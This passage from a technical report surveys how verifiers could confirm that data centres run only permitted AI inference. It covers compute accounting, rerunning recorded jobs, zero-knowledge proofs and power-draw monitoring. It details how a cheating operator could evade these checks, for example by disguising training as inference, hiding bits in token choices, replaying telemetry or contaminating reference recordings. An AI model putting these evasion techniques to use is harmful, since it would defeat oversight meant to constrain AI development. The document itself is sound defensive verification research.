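Sampling cannot expose work that has no record, so the gateway described by Cankaya and colleagues hashes all traffic. Petrie and colleagues describe a complementary method, compute accounting, in which the operations in all declared jobs must add up to the data centre's total capacity. A developer could use it to prove that it had not trained a model above some limit, by showing that none of its jobs belonged to such a training run and that no capacity was left over for one.

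Compute accounting suits training better than inference. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and typically perform less than half the operations they could. An honest inference site would therefore leave more than half its capacity unexplained. To reduce the unexplained part to 1%, the operator would have to fill the idle capacity with pointless arithmetic. Probably no one could do this without severely slowing the service.

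### Checks that miss false records

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If a check detects one only with probability d, each draw exposes a violation with probability d × p, and the limit on the share of false records becomes about 3/(d × n). The table shows how quickly the result weakens as d falls.

| Clean checks | Largest false share if every check works | If a check catches half of false records | If a check catches one in ten |
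|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 30% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.30% |

The Verifier can make up for a weak check by checking more records. If a check catches one false record in ten, 30,000 clean results are as good as 3,000 from a perfect check. But the Verifier has to know d, the probability that a check catches a false record, and a high average d is not enough. A Prover who finds one kind of false record that the software never catches will use only that kind, and more checks won't help because d is zero for those records.

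Even a check that catches every false step it examines can mislead if the false steps are few but important. Baker and colleagues say a Verifier must establish both that rerunning the declared work gives the claimed results, which they call faithfulness, and that the Prover could not feasibly have produced the declaration without doing the work, which they call uniqueness. They point to attacks on training records in which discrepancies occur only at rare transition points. For example, a Prover might join an innocent history to the weights of a secretly trained model, so that almost every recorded step is genuine. If one step in 100,000 is false, 3,000 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. The Verifier could truthfully report that at most 0.1% of the steps are false, even though the history as a whole is fabricated.

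Baker and colleagues suggest making forgery harder by limiting the resources a forger can use. If compute accounting works, a Prover can use no more computing power to invent a record than the declared work would have taken. For inference, the Verifier can also require that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a way to check every training step instead of a sample. The trainer records each update to the weights, and a checker reads the whole record once, which takes substantially less work than repeating the run. This prevents a rare false step from going unchecked because it fell between samples. However, the checking work still grows in proportion to the length of the run, so the method gives up the main advantage of sampling.

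### Why a match does not prove inference

A successful recomputation shows that the declared program turns the declared input into the recorded output, but not what the program was for. Training is as repeatable as inference, because a rerun from the same weights with the same data and settings produces the same new weights. Shavit's scheme depends on this. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes verifying training runs with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was done as stated without revealing its secret inputs. A Prover could therefore train a new model, declare only that a certain program turned one file into another, and pass every check.

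This matters little if the agreement allows training up to a limit, because the parties then expect to find training and want to measure it. It matters a great deal for inference-only verification, which is meant to confirm that the chips run only permitted, finished models. Cankaya and colleagues treat the accuracy of a declaration and its compliance with the rules as separate problems, and their gateway addresses only accuracy.

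A Verifier that can read the program may still misclassify the work, because the Prover may have made the code deliberately confusing or may use a training method that the Verifier has never seen. Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure that correctly decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. The Verifier therefore has to accept some mistakes or restrict which programs the Prover may run.

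If the reruns take place on the Prover's own machines to protect its secrets, the Verifier may not be able to read the program. It would then see only how much data goes in and out and how long the computation takes.

### Approved models and restricted programs

With an approved-model list, verifiers don't have to classify each job. The parties agree on which models and inference programs are acceptable and record a hash of each. A job passes only if it used listed weights and code and the rerun reproduces its output. Cankaya would extend the list to scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in several steps.

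Comparing a hash with a list requires no judgement, so two computers built by rivals should always agree on the answer. Approving a new entry does require judgement, because a training routine hidden in an approved program would pass every later check. Experts from both sides would have to study the code closely, and the Prover may regard that code as a trade secret. Developers also change their inference software often, and many serve versions of a model adjusted for particular customers. Each change would need a new entry, and a longer list that changes more often gives a cheat more opportunities.

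A list also does not prevent a variant of the reinforcement-learning evasion that Clymer describes. An approved model could generate attempts that a hidden site uses to train a different model, and every attempt would be genuine inference.

Restricting the format of programs would give developers more freedom than a fixed list. The parties could require each program to be a graph of standard mathematical operations with a limited number of steps, for instance in StableHLO, an existing format for machine-learning computations. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, so it does not rule out a reliable test for a narrow enough class. A checking program could look for signs of training, such as the backward pass, in which the chips work back through the model to calculate how each weight should change.

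But some training methods have no backward pass. They make small random changes to the weights, run the model forward, and keep the changes that improve its answers. Each run looks like inference with a slightly different model. A format rule would have to stop these methods too. The simplest way would be to forbid weights not on the approved list, but developers would then lose much of the freedom the format was supposed to give them. Nobody has yet published a test that reliably separates training from inference in code written to deceive it.

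### Limits on what each job can take in, put out and compute

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a test that does not require reading the program. They call a data centre's work compartmentalized if it divides into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. The agreement sets these three limits. They argue that inference naturally fits this pattern and that training a leading model cannot, even with an algorithm designed to evade the test.

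Before any jobs run, the Prover commits to a frozen copy of the model's weights and the inference code. Every job must be reproducible from that copy and the job's input alone. A Verifier could test this by choosing a recorded job at random and having the Prover rerun it on an isolated machine that holds only the frozen files and the job's input. If the recorded output appears within the time allowed, the job needed nothing else. The Verifier does not need to see the weights or the code.

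One of the paper's authors estimates that a large training run would exceed the limit on data, computation or both by a factor of at least a million. The estimate allows an inference job a generous million tokens of input, or about 2 megabytes. A training run on a trillion tokens, 30 to 100 times fewer than current leading models use, would need about 2 terabytes of text. If the Prover declared the whole run as one job, the input would be a million times too large.

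The computation would be too large by a similar factor. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token and inference about two, so the run would take about three million times as much computation as the million-token job. The factor may be somewhat lower, because inference takes more computation per token when the text is very long.

The Prover could instead declare each small training step as a separate job with a million tokens. The text would then fit, but each step also needs the weights from the previous step, which are not in the frozen copy, and the running averages that guide training. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the author estimates this training state at 10 to 20 terabytes. All of it would count as input, and it would be five to ten million times the 2-megabyte limit. Even if the Prover could compress 10 terabytes a hundredfold without ruining the training,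 the remaining 100 gigabytes would be 50,000 times the limit.

Sending only the latest change to the weights would not solve the problem. With Covenant's compression, one update for a trillion-parameter model takes up 27 gigabytes, still more than 13,000 times the limit. Each job would also need all the changes made since the frozen copy, because every job starts from that copy.

In a more elaborate evasion, the Prover would keep the training state outside the monitored servers and use their chips only for arithmetic. Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying large tables of numbers, which the Prover could cut into small blocks. Two blocks of 700 by 700 numbers just fit into 2 megabytes, and multiplying them takes about 700 million operations. Training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the Prover would have to send in about 17 billion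 terabytes of blocks. This would take almost five months if 1,400 racks each received 1 terabyte a second, the full speed of their frontend connections. Under a cap of 10 megabytes a second per rack, it would take nearly 40,000 years. The limits on single jobs therefore work best alongside a limit on total traffic.

The margin is much smaller for modest changes to an existing model. An adapter (a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA) with half a million parameters takes up about 1 megabyte. The Prover could include it in the input with some training text, receive an improved version as the output, and send that back in the next job, with every job staying within a 2-megabyte limit. Compartmentalization targets the training of leading models from scratch, so other measures would have to deal with small adapters.

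The Prover also must not replace the frozen copy too often, because each replacement brings in terabytes of new weights at once, and those weights could contain the progress of a secret run. If the agreement allows one replacement a month, a secret run that relies on these replacements can carry its full state forward only 12 times a year. Updating the models every day would weaken this protection.

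### Few checks, but strict conditions

Limiting the size of each job makes the sampling result much more useful. If the Verifier reruns one job in 1,000, the Prover has a 5% chance of falsely reporting 3,000 jobs without being caught. Without a size limit, those 3,000 jobs could contain an entire training run. If each job is limited to the computation needed for inference on a million tokens, together they provide enough to train on about a billion tokens, a thousandth of the number in the author's example. This holds only if the Verifier can also account for the chips' time, since a false record may understate how much computation took place.

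Lucid Computing says its own bandwidth-cap design avoids three burdens of recomputation: building and paying for the machines that do the rechecking, giving a Verifier access to weights or unencrypted data, and rewriting models and their surrounding software so that a rerun gives the same result. All three remain even if the Verifier makes only a few hundred checks, because the Prover does not know which jobs it will have to reproduce and must prepare every one. Lucid has an interest in the comparison, but it concedes that recomputation offers stronger guarantees if the parties implement it correctly.

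Limits on each job would also constrain ordinary services. The intermediate results that a chatbot stores during a long conversation may take roughly 30 kilobytes per token in a recent large model, or 30 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 2 megabytes for the text itself. An operator could not pass these results from one job to the next under a 2-megabyte limit. It would have to either treat the whole conversation as one job, which makes each check larger, or process the text again for every reply.

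Video would be harder to support, since even a short clip can exceed 2 megabytes. Raising the input limit to 200 megabytes would allow many clips, but it would also reduce the margin against training by a factor of 100 and let in adapters 100 times larger.

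## Experiments on recomputation and cryptographic proofs

The sampling rule assumes that an honest record passes every check, but rerunning honest work often gives a slightly different result because of rounding. Researchers have tested statistical checks that tolerate these differences, and engineers have written software that removes them. Cryptographers are developing proofs that would let the Verifier check work without rerunning it.

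### Why the same prompt gives different numbers

A chip stores each value with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an online summary of work by the company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

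A language model adds up thousands of products to calculate a single number, and the chips split each sum into parts. How they split it often depends on the batch, the group of requests they process together. The batch size changes with the load on the server, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are sending prompts at the same time. Willison quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that this changing load is the main cause of the varying answers. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations.

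Different GPU models and software versions also add numbers in different orders. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, one customer's tokens can affect which parts process another customer's tokens.

The differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the software picks, and so change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion parameters. The software always took the highest-scoring token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

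Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens match when a second machine recalculates an answer with the same seed. At 98%, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about 20 mismatches. A Verifier who treated each one as a violation would constantly raise false alarms. If the Verifier ignored them, a Prover could choose between two plausible tokens in each of those 20 places to hide 20 bits in the answer. Rinberg and colleagues' results imply that a skilled attacker could hide more, about 0.1 bits per token, or 100 bits in an answer of that length.

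### A check that tolerates rounding

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, measures how far each recorded token differs from the one the Verifier's own copy of the model would have picked. Many inference programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. Anyone with the seed can recreate the random numbers, so the two picks can differ only if the scores do.

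The Verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the model together. This often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer did, and it prevents an early mismatch from changing everything after it. The result for each position is zero if the Verifier's token matches the recorded one, and otherwise the gap between the two tokens' totals. The Verifier averages the results over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

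Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts in each of nine configurations per model. Some configurations used the same calculation on different GPUs or with different software. Others contained a deliberate change, such as weights rounded to 4 bits, less precise intermediate results, a wrong seed, or a higher "temperature", which makes the choice of words more random.

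With false alarms limited to 1%, the method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting less precise intermediate results typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because such small changes often leave more than 95% of tokens the same.

The method worked less well when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. In that case, the basic version could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for the 30-billion-parameter model. When the Verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough. This is a problem for Cankaya's evaluation room, because cross-checks are safest with chips from different supply chains, but a rerun is most sensitive on the type of chip that did the original work.

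Karvonen and colleagues also tried to evade their own checks. They adjusted the temperature of an altered model to make the average look normal, and the performance of a simpler check, which uses only the probability the model assigns to each recorded token, fell to near chance. Token-DiFR still detected the change.

These results are useful to a customer who suspects that a supplier is cutting corners. In one set of tests cited by the paper, some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version. Verifying a treaty is harder. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a Verifier who made 10,000 checks a day would get about 100 false alarms. Averaging over more tokens would reduce that number, but it would also hide rare violations, since a Prover who falsified one request in 10,000 would barely change the average. The main experiments tested deliberate changes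 to settings and deliberately introduced bugs, but not a secretly retrained version of the same model.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. The Prover saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal numbers while generating the answer, and the Verifier compares it with its own. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar fingerprint in *TOPLOC*, but Activation-DiFR's uses 25–75% less data.

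However, neither fingerprint shows that the model wrote the text. A Prover could write any text, run the approved model over it and save a matching fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the Prover would still have to pay to run the correct model. That expense would discourage a company that cheats to save money, but not a state that wants to smuggle out data.

### Software that gives the same result every time

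If honest reruns always matched exactly, the Verifier could treat any mismatch as a fault or a violation. Batch-invariant software makes reruns match exactly on a given type of chip by adding numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the chip is processing. This is slower because the chip can no longer switch to the fastest method for each batch size.

Early methods for making a model's outputs repeatable were slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-parameter model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this method had an overhead of 61.5%, which LMSYS reduced to about 34% in its own software. In a test for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower software,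 and throughput fell by 56%.

Developers that use such software in production report much lower overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large Chinese models, describes the overhead of its batch-invariant software as minimal. DeepSeek wrote two versions of one central calculation for different loads and made both add in the same order. In an online discussion of the July calculation on bandwidth caps, one contributor put Thinking Machines' overhead at 5% in its production training runs. *Detent* (2026) makes widely used inference programs batch-invariant by controlling how they select among existing calculation routines, and its title claims "near-stock speed".

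The lower figures probably reflect engineering effort more than disagreement about the facts. *LLM-42* warns that faster batch-invariant software would take extensive work for each model and each type of hardware. A company like DeepSeek can do that work for its own models, but a smaller operator with many models might not be able to.

The remaining overhead matters because it applies to every request. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, a 5% overhead equals 10,000 GPUs, or $300 million at $30,000 each. *LLM-42* proposes to generate tokens with fast software, recheck them in a fixed order and redo any that differ, so that only requests needing repeatable answers need extra computation. Under a treaty, every request would have to be repeatable, so that saving would mostly disappear.

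The Prover could also keep its fast software and record enough information to repeat the original order of additions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) measured how outputs depend on batch size in vLLM, a common inference program. Some batch sizes gave identical results because the chip added numbers in the same order for all of them. While the model was writing an answer, these matches became rarer as the text grew longer, so recording the exact batch size would be safer than approximating it.

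Neither approach makes different types of chip round numbers the same way. A Verifier with different hardware would have to imitate the original chip's arithmetic step by step, which is slower, or fall back on a statistical check.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to choose whether to recheck work on the Prover's machines or the Verifier's. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) states that, besides preserving secrecy, such a proof must let an honest party prove a true statement and prevent a dishonest party from proving a false one.

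Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and checking the result can take much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Suppose someone claims to have multiplied two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. Repeating this in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead choose a column of 1,000 random numbers, multiply it by the second table and then by the first, and separately multiply the original column by the claimed result. This takes three million multiplications. If the claimed result is wrong, the two resulting columns will almost certainly differ.

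A proof of inference combines checks of this kind with hash commitments:

1. The Prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on a request and keeps the intermediate numbers.
3. It expresses the computation as a set of equations that hold only if every step is correct, and commits to the numbers that satisfy them.
4. A hash of those commitments determines which random checks the proof must pass, so the Prover cannot choose easy ones.
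5. The Prover sends the answers, disguised with random numbers, and the Verifier tests them against the equations without seeing the weights.

Some steps are hard to express this way. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model's computation one layer at a time, lists several that need more than addition and multiplication, including the step that turns scores into probabilities.

The Verifier needs no AI chip to check a proof and can use an ordinary processor made in its own country.

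### The falling cost of proofs

Proofs have long required too much computation for routine use. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to commit to the weights. They repeat an estimate from *TOPLOC* that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but a Prover who waits until the answer is complete can run all its tokens through the model in one pass.

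In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described cryptographic proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) tested small models, proving 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open model, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, which makes FlashProve more than 5,000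 times faster.

| System | Model | Published speed |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per proof |
| *DeepProve* | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| Earlier proof of Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick with 4-bit weights | 110 tokens a second |

Part of the gain comes from Maverick's design. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the proving work grows with the 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token, not all 400 billion. FlashProve also runs faster when it handles requests in groups, proving 111 tokens a second with 24 requests at a time but only 17 with one. A Prover would therefore do better to collect the Verifier's challenges and answer them together.

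Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, or 94 times when the ordinary system was most heavily loaded. The comparison is inexact because the ordinary system used 8-bit weights. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one.

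FlashProve is the only system in the table that handles a model of commercial size at a practical speed. It is still a laboratory prototype, which limited each request to 1,024 tokens and did not serve real customers. But companies have their own reasons to develop it further. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, it is commercially useful to prove which model version is running, partly because developers want to detect tampering by insiders.

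### A budget of 100 GPUs

Even slow proofs can be useful if the Verifier asks for only a few. Suppose a site with 200,000 GPUs sets aside 100 of them, or 0.05%, for proofs like those of zkLLM. Each GPU completes one every 803 seconds, so together they make

100 × 86,400 / 803 ≈ 10,760 proofs a day.

If the Verifier picks 10,760 requests at random and every proof is valid, then by the sampling rule at most 3/10,760 of the day's requests, or just under 0.028%, are non-compliant, with 95% confidence. At a site that handles 17 billion requests a day, up to 4.7 million could still be non-compliant.

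The calculation assumes a 13-billion-parameter model and one proof per request. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 hours per proof. The same 100 GPUs would then make only 140 proofs a day, and the limit would rise to about 2%.

With FlashProve, one H100 can prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day. That is nearly as many as 100 GPUs making zkLLM-type proofs, and FlashProve's figure is for a much larger model. A hundred H100s could prove about 930,000 requests a day and lower the limit to 0.00032%, or 55,000 requests out of 17 billion. The Verifier would need about 230 processor threads to check all the proofs.

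The proofs would add up to about 17 terabytes a day. Because the Prover chooses the random numbers that disguise its secrets, it could hide data in those numbers. The Verifier would therefore do better to check the proofs inside the data centre and let only the results out.

Proofs are practical when checking a small share of requests is enough. To prove one request in 1,000, the Prover would need extra capacity equal to 7–9% of the site's inference work, compared with 0.1% to rerun the same share on similar hardware. A site could use proofs for its most secret models and recomputation for the rest.

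### What a valid proof can miss

A proof has to cover everything that influenced the answer. To write the 10,001st token of a conversation, a model uses intermediate results that it stored for the first 10,000. If the Prover proves only the last step, it can put false numbers in the stored results. Proving every earlier step as well could multiply the computation needed to check one token by 10,000.

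Specialists raised this objection to a proposal by the July calculation's author. In the author's experiments on tiny models, a proof took over a million times as long as the original computation. At that rate, a site that set aside 0.1% of its capacity for proofs could prove only one token in a billion, which the author thought might be enough.

In response to the objection, the author suggested that the Prover could commit to the stored results as it went and later prove any single step. But each step would then produce about 30 kilobytes of stored results, compared with 17 bits for a token. A Prover that falsified a billion steps before it could expect to get caught would have moved about 30 terabytes of unexplained data between its racks.

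FlashProve avoids the problem by proving the whole request, so its 1,024-token limit matters. If proving time grew only in proportion to length, a million-token request would take one H100 about two and a half hours. With 100 H100s, the Verifier could check about 950 such requests a day, and the limit on the non-compliant share would be 0.32%.

Rounding also complicates proofs, because they work most easily with whole numbers and AI chips normally use rounded fractions. The July author found that a whole-number version of a model took about a tenth as much work to prove but sometimes ranked a different token first than the original did. Allowing for these differences left room for about 0.3 bits of hidden information per token, three times the figure from Rinberg and colleagues' results.

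The equations themselves may be wrong. Suppose a proof has to show that 17 divided by 5 is 3 with a remainder of 2. Checking that 17 = 5 × 3 + 2 is not enough, because 17 = 5 × 2 + 7 is also true. Unless another condition requires the remainder to be less than 5, a Prover can "prove" that the answer is 2 with a remainder of 7. Cryptographers call such a set of equations an under-constrained circuit. Flaws of this kind have let people prove false statements without anyone noticing, and more sampling would not expose the flaws.

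FlashProve tries to rule out such errors with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It proves that its protocol rejects false statements and compares its fast verifier with a slow one written in Lean. The two gave the same result on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates the proofs. A bug in that program should not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could reveal the weights, so the Prover has as much reason as the Verifier to inspect the code.

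Even a perfect proof may reveal more than the Prover wants. Most proof systems hide the model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number of layers and how they connect, because the Verifier has to know the equations. Maverick's architecture is public, so the FlashProve experiment revealed nothing secret, but a company's newest model may depend on design ideas that a rival could copy. A proposed system for proving whole training runs would keep the architecture secret as well. Its designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

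## Experiments on power draw and other physical signals

Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so the current in its supply cable varies with the work. A Verifier can measure that current without access to code, weights or customers' data. Unlike recomputation and cryptographic proofs, this measurement does not depend on records that the Prover keeps or software that the Prover adapts.

### Why training and inference draw power differently

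A training step consists of a forward pass through the model, a backward pass and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Inference has only the forward pass. The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's arithmetic circuits are less busy and its current draw dips briefly.

Training on a large cluster adds a slower rhythm to the power draw, because thousands of GPUs compute nearly in step, pause to exchange their corrections, and compute again. An H100's draw drops by about 80% almost instantly when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), a design for a rack power supply. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites production jobs whose power swings repeated at intervals from one second to a few tens of seconds. Inference servers add and drop requests at every step, so their power draw fluctuates without a regular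 rhythm.

The swings can be large enough to show up on the public grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia. Data-centre workloads caused a 2.5-second cycle that Dominion's engineers at first mistook for an instability in the grid.

A sensor that clamps around a cable is cheap, and inspectors can fit it to a machine already in use. Its readings don't pass through any chip or program that the Prover controls, so the Verifier only has to protect the sensor and its own recorder. The Prover will still want the sensor to be no faster than necessary, because a fast sensor can also pick up secrets.

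### Three experiments on single machines

Three studies from 2026 tested how well such signals identify training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that picks up the magnetic field around a cable. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, used data from counters that NVIDIA's GPUs already keep. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a coil, but trained its detector only on permitted work.

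| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current, about 10 million readings a second | Nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | Supply current, about 200,000 readings a second |
| Source of the readings | A probe the Verifier would own | The Prover's machine | A probe the Verifier would own |
| Hardware | One H200 GPU | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to eight GPUs at a time | One H200 GPU |
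| AI workloads | 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | Language, image and speech models, with training runs of up to 70 billion parameters | One language model of 168 million parameters |
| Recordings | 1,610, each five seconds long | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |

Gargiulo and Kulp trained a classifier to sort recordings into training, inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models that were not in its training data, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower probe would work nearly as well.

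They also disguised training as inference in four ways. When the classifier had been given no examples of a disguise, it caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four, but only 48–88% for the hardest. Adding a rule based on the dip during the optimizer update raised the detection rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69% in the models with published figures.

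These recordings were easier to classify than recordings from a real data centre would be. Each contained one continuous workload, and every training recording included at least one complete update. The inference recordings covered only prefill, in which a model reads a prompt, and not decoding, in which it writes the answer.

### Readings that the Prover's machine reports

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly, but it wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows that contained no training. It was also over 99% accurate on undisguised work run on GPU models missing from its training data. It relied mainly on how the readings changed over time. A simpler test, based on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, would have confused inference with training, because 101 of 286 inference set-ups fell within the range typical of training.

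Over five rounds, researchers invented 20 families of ways to disguise AI training, and retrained the classifier after each round. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs, even when it had no examples of that disguise. It caught 43–87% when the disguise was designed with knowledge of the classifier's internals.

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. Software on the Prover's machine collects them, so a Prover could replay old readings from honest inference while it trains a model, and a better classifier would not help. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require tamper-resistant counters, signed messages and secure boot, but these again require trusting the chip. Vendors' fleet-monitoring software has the same weakness. Telemetry is better suited to a cloud company that controls its own machines and wants to know whether a customer is training a model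 on them.

An outside meter can expose activity that the GPU's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's own. The rest of the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts during several kinds of disguised training, because the disguise kept the CPU busy.

### A detector that learns only permitted work

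A classifier trained on known disguises may fail against a new one. Scher and Thiergart suggested recording the Prover's permitted workloads and flagging anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this idea on a GPU hosted by Amodo Design.

The permitted work was idling, reading prompts and writing answers. Kimpson divided the current into five-second windows and described each by 25 features, such as how its energy was spread across frequencies. A program learned what these features look like during permitted work, without any examples of model training, and scored each new window by how unusual it was. He set the alarm threshold so that 95% of windows from separate recordings of permitted work scored below it.

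The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that checked a new window every second and raised an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows were unusual. During one test day, 188 episodes of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with permitted inference on the same chip. The monitor detected all 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

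The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. Only about 28 minutes were inference, all of it spent writing answers.

The margin between permitted work and everything else was thin, with scores of 0.39 to 0.68 for permitted work and 0.66 to 0.71 for hidden training, open training and non-AI work. An alarm therefore means only that the work is unlike what the Prover declared. The monitor raised an alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged a run that calculated updates and discarded them.

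Learning from the monitored chip seems to have an advantage over importing a classifier. When Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's method and data to his own recordings, the version trained on disguises labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The version trained without them mostly accepted prompt reading but missed one hidden run completely.

### Corrupted reference recordings

This method's greatest weakness is the reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work. Inspectors have to make these recordings on the Prover's chip while the Prover controls what runs there.

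Some mistakes in the reference are easier to notice than others. When Kimpson left idling out of it altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any inspector would have noticed. But when he left idling out of the recordings that the program learned from and kept it in those that set the threshold, the threshold rose. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so from outside it looked like a monitor watching an honest Prover.

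A cheat could cause the same silent failure by training during the recording session. In Kimpson's tests, mixing 90 seconds of training into 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold was enough to let one kind of hidden training go undetected. Training in the recordings that the program learned from had a similar effect, because the program then classified training as normal.

Inspectors can test a monitor by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. This test exposed the monitor with the idling mistake, which flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the monitor with 90 seconds of contamination, which flagged over 99% of open training but missed the hidden run. The test run has to closely resemble the hidden training, so a Verifier needs examples of disguised training even though the detector is not trained on them.

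Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days. In a rough check, a short reference from one day flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days. Witnessing is difficult when the inspector cannot see what a chip is doing, which is why the Verifier wanted a sensor. Wiping the memory and then loading an approved program would make the recording more credible. Warhead inspectors face a similar problem, since they must establish that a reference item is genuine before comparing a weapon with it.

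### From one GPU to a hall of thousands

Experiments on one GPU cannot show what a meter at the entrance to a data centre would record. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that the rhythm of training changed the power draw of a single A100 by only about 0.4%, because a lone chip does not have to wait for others. In a data centre, the power draw of chips in the same run rises and falls together, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. With 10,000 chips, the shared swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but independent noise grows only about 100-fold.

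The researchers had no measurements from a real data hall, so they simulated one. Their detector splits five minutes of power readings into 16-second frames and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from frame to frame. It has to track this frequency because slow or overheating chips change the pace of a training run. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Ordinary billing meters, which report every 15 minutes or every hour, are too slow.

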